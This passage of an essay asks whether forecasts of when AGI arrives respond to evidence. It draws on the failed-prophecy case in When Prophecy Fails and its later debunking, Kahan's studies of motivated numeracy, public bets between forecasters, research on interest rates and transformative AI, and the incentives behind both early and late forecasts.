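Van Leeuwen's most striking example of belief that resists evidence is the doomsday group in *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists joined the group undercover. They reported that its members made little effort to win converts before the prophecy failed. When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world, and the members eagerly began telling everyone. Festinger took this as evidence for *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people may relieve by defending a failed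 belief even harder.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this is untrue. The group had been seeking converts for months by writing to editors, planning a book and trying to persuade visiting teenagers. The researchers also interfered. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the night of the failure he left the house, came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the world being spared only after that. The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick anyone up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy. Other studies of failed prophecies mostly found that the failures damaged belief or recruitment.

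Kelly's paper doesn't refute cognitive dissonance in general. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, became more committed to UFOs after her prediction failed. Martin also admitted little in her retraction, since she denied having expected what she had predicted.

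The members treated the dated prophecy much like a factual belief. They acted on it in ordinary life. Charles Laughead lost his job for promoting it, and people removed all the metal from their clothes before the flight. They also gave it up within weeks of the date, but kept the undated belief that aliens were in contact with the Earth. This is a single case, and Kelly has little evidence about the less prominent members, but it is weak support for the idea that believers ignore failed dates.

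*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Kelly's findings undermine an essay by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that relied on Festinger's book. Many people who expect human-level AI soon write on that forum. The post is slight evidence against the charge that they tolerate no criticism, since members of a sect don't usually publish corrections to their founder's sources.

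### Do the dates give way?

Most published forecasts of early dates are factual beliefs by the test of evidence, because the people who made them have moved their dates later as well as earlier. But forecasters could change their dates and still keep an undated conviction, as Martin did. Someone who said AGI was "two years away" in 2023, 2024 and 2025 would have revised her date every year without changing her mind about how close it was. Her forecast would pass the test only if she lengthened her estimate of the wait after disappointing years. In 2025, several prominent forecasters did move their dates later by more than the time that had passed.

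The sceptics' counterpart to this undated conviction is that AI will always lack something essential. In spring 2025, sceptics on forums cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find fairly easy, because the leading models scored below 5%. They said in advance that a high score would show some progress towards AGI, though no score could prove a system was AGI. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize. A sceptic who had set that condition should change his forecast, even if only a little. If he instead says the puzzles were never informative, he is playing Van Leeuwen's Evidence Game.

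The view that AGI is impossible is harder to classify. If someone is certain of it, no benchmark result can make them less certain, so the view fails the test as far as observations of AI go. But a philosopher who believes it because of an argument about mathematics might abandon it at once if someone found an error in the argument, so the view would be vulnerable to criticism of its reasoning.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied how people reason about factual questions that have become tied to their group identity. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2017, 1,111 American adults interpreted invented data. Some read the results of a skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. A careless reader might conclude from the 223 that the cream works, but 75% of patients improved with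 it and 84% without it. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of handgun bans on crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream results correctly, but they read the gun results correctly mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap between the two political sides was therefore widest among the most numerate.

Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun policy, but disagreeing with all their friends can harm them socially. The same could be true of a researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI by 2030, or of one whose colleagues all think the idea is silly. If so, technical skill might help people defend their predicted dates without making those dates more accurate. However, other researchers have had mixed success in repeating Kahan's result. A large American study in 2023 found no link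 between numerical ability and this kind of bias.

It is also unclear whether dates for AGI have become signs of group loyalty, as opinions about guns have. The LEAP panel's answers hardly vary by occupation, which suggests that on the whole they haven't. Researchers could test this more directly by giving people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late the same table of numbers, labelled for some as a trial of a skin cream and for others as a trial of AI agents. If the early and late groups read the skin cream version equally well but misread the AI version in opposite directions, the critics would have good evidence that loyalty affects how people read the data.

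### Putting money on it

Van Leeuwen's other test is whether a person acts on a view in every setting. A father who writes that AI will never do serious legal work, but privately tells his daughter not to become a lawyer, doesn't act on his view at home. Other cases are harder to judge, because someone whose median date is 2028 can still sensibly pay into a pension.

Bets are a clearer sign, and people on both sides have made them. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would have passed a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. Each staked $10,000 for charity. In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about ten tasks that range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI can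 do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. On those terms Brundage would expect to lose money unless he thought the chance of success was above 91%. He may have had other reasons to accept, since a public bet also brings attention.

The small number of bets on early dates doesn't show that believers are insincere, because it is hard to find terms that suit both sides. A believer who wins will have little use for the money if AGI makes everyone rich, and none if it kills everyone. Suppose a believer gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030, a sceptic gives it 10%, and the believer thinks a dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to her after AGI arrives. She should risk $100 only if the sceptic puts up at least $1,000, but the sceptic should put up no more than $900. No terms suit them both, even though both are willing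 to bet and their estimates differ by 40 percentage points.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This lets the believer spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, but the sceptic has to trust him to repay it. In effect, Yudkowsky took out a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who shares his view and can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to take the bank loan.

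### What interest rates might reveal

If many people borrowed for that reason, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that this would happen whether people expected AI to enrich everyone or to kill them. As Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains, people who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to die see little point in saving. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend. Chow and colleagues found that real (after-inflation) interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or the markets were badly wrong.

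Suppose lenders think there is a probability *p* that AI will make repayment worthless to them within 30 years. For a 30-year loan repaid in a single sum at the end, they will need extra interest *x* each year such that (1 + *x*)³⁰ = 1 / (1 − *p*).

| Chance that repayment will be worthless | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.5 points |
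| 90% | 8.0 points |

Low long-term rates would therefore be strong evidence that investors are not 90% sure of such an outcome, but very little evidence that they don't give it a 10% chance. A 10% chance would add only about a third of a percentage point, which other influences on interest rates, such as government borrowing, could easily hide. The effect is also smaller if AGI only makes people somewhat richer. If investors gave it a 50% chance and thought it would halve the value of a repaid dollar to them, they would ask for about one extra percentage point.

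Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also examined how markets react to news, using 30 major model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds, the returns investors get by buying at the current price, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast.

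This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats it as a puzzle. In an earlier version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used a simple economic model in which such falls mean that investors expect less growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. In the 2026 version, they suggest that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields must mean that investors expect less growth.

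One possible explanation is that people who fear that AI will take their jobs save more, which pushes interest rates down. In theory, AI could move rates in either direction. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca. In one, people race to invest before AI labour becomes the main source of income, and interest rates rise. In the other, growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year and the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Marginal Revolution adds that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mostly produces more of what people already own, extra money later is worth less to them, but if it produces new things, such as extra decades of healthy life, people may want to save for those.

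Until economists agree on whether expecting AGI raises or lowers interest rates, neither side can use the markets as evidence. A sceptic can read low rates as a sign that investors don't expect AGI, and a believer can read falling yields as a sign that they do, but the two readings rely on different models. In March 2026 Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the original argument, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates, on a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

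### Who gains from which date

Money can also influence what people say without changing what they believe. AI companies raise funds by promising AGI soon. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that even the definitions of AGI suit the people who write them, and mentions a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI counted a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Warnings can be profitable too. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says some of those warning about AI are company heads who would gain from regulation that kept competitors out. From the opposite political direction, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about the existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

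Sceptics have incentives as well. Writers whose newsletters and books expose hype need hype to write about, and a scholar who spent thirty years on a rival approach to AI has reason to hope that the current one fails. Mind Matters News, which reprinted parts of Heaven's essay with approval, asks its readers for donations in the name of "human exceptionalism", a cause that would be harder to defend if a machine matched people at most cognitive work.

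If a company head would predict AGI within three years whatever his researchers told him, his prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so listeners should ignore it rather than count it against early dates. The same applies to a columnist who would call every new model a disappointment. Statements deserve more attention when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal makes it hard to accuse him of choosing his dates for money, but it doesn't make the dates more accurate. Charles Laughead also lost a great deal because of his mistaken belief in the flood.

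Temperament may matter as much as money. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has said that optimists and pessimists about how AI will turn out differ mostly in mood, and that he himself is "mildly depressed". Mood might also affect when someone expects human-level AI to arrive, but optimists and pessimists often expect it at about the same time, as Kokotajlo and Demis Hassabis do.

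### Beliefs with bad origins and public dates

Even if a critic showed that someone believes in early AGI because he fears death, the belief might still be true. Johannes Kepler looked for harmony among the planets because he thought God had put it there, and the law he published in 1619, relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, still holds to a very good approximation. Astronomers accept it because it matches how the planets move. People's reasons for holding a belief matter more when others have to take their word for it. Someone who can't check what a company's staff have seen has good reason to ask what they hope for, but no longer has that reason once she can test the model herself.

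A forecast about machines also differs from most religious doctrines in that people can see it fail. If someone predicts that AI will do the work of a top professional in every office job by 2030, sceptics and believers can both check when that year comes, whereas the doctrine that the soul is immortal has no date for checking it.

Some religious claims have had dates too. The American preacher William Miller and his followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many of them gave up, but a minority decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. That minority grew into a lasting church. If a company announced on the last day of its forecast that it had human-level AI, but didn't let outsiders test the system, the public would have about as much reason to believe the company as the Millerites' neighbours had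 to believe that the event had happened in heaven.
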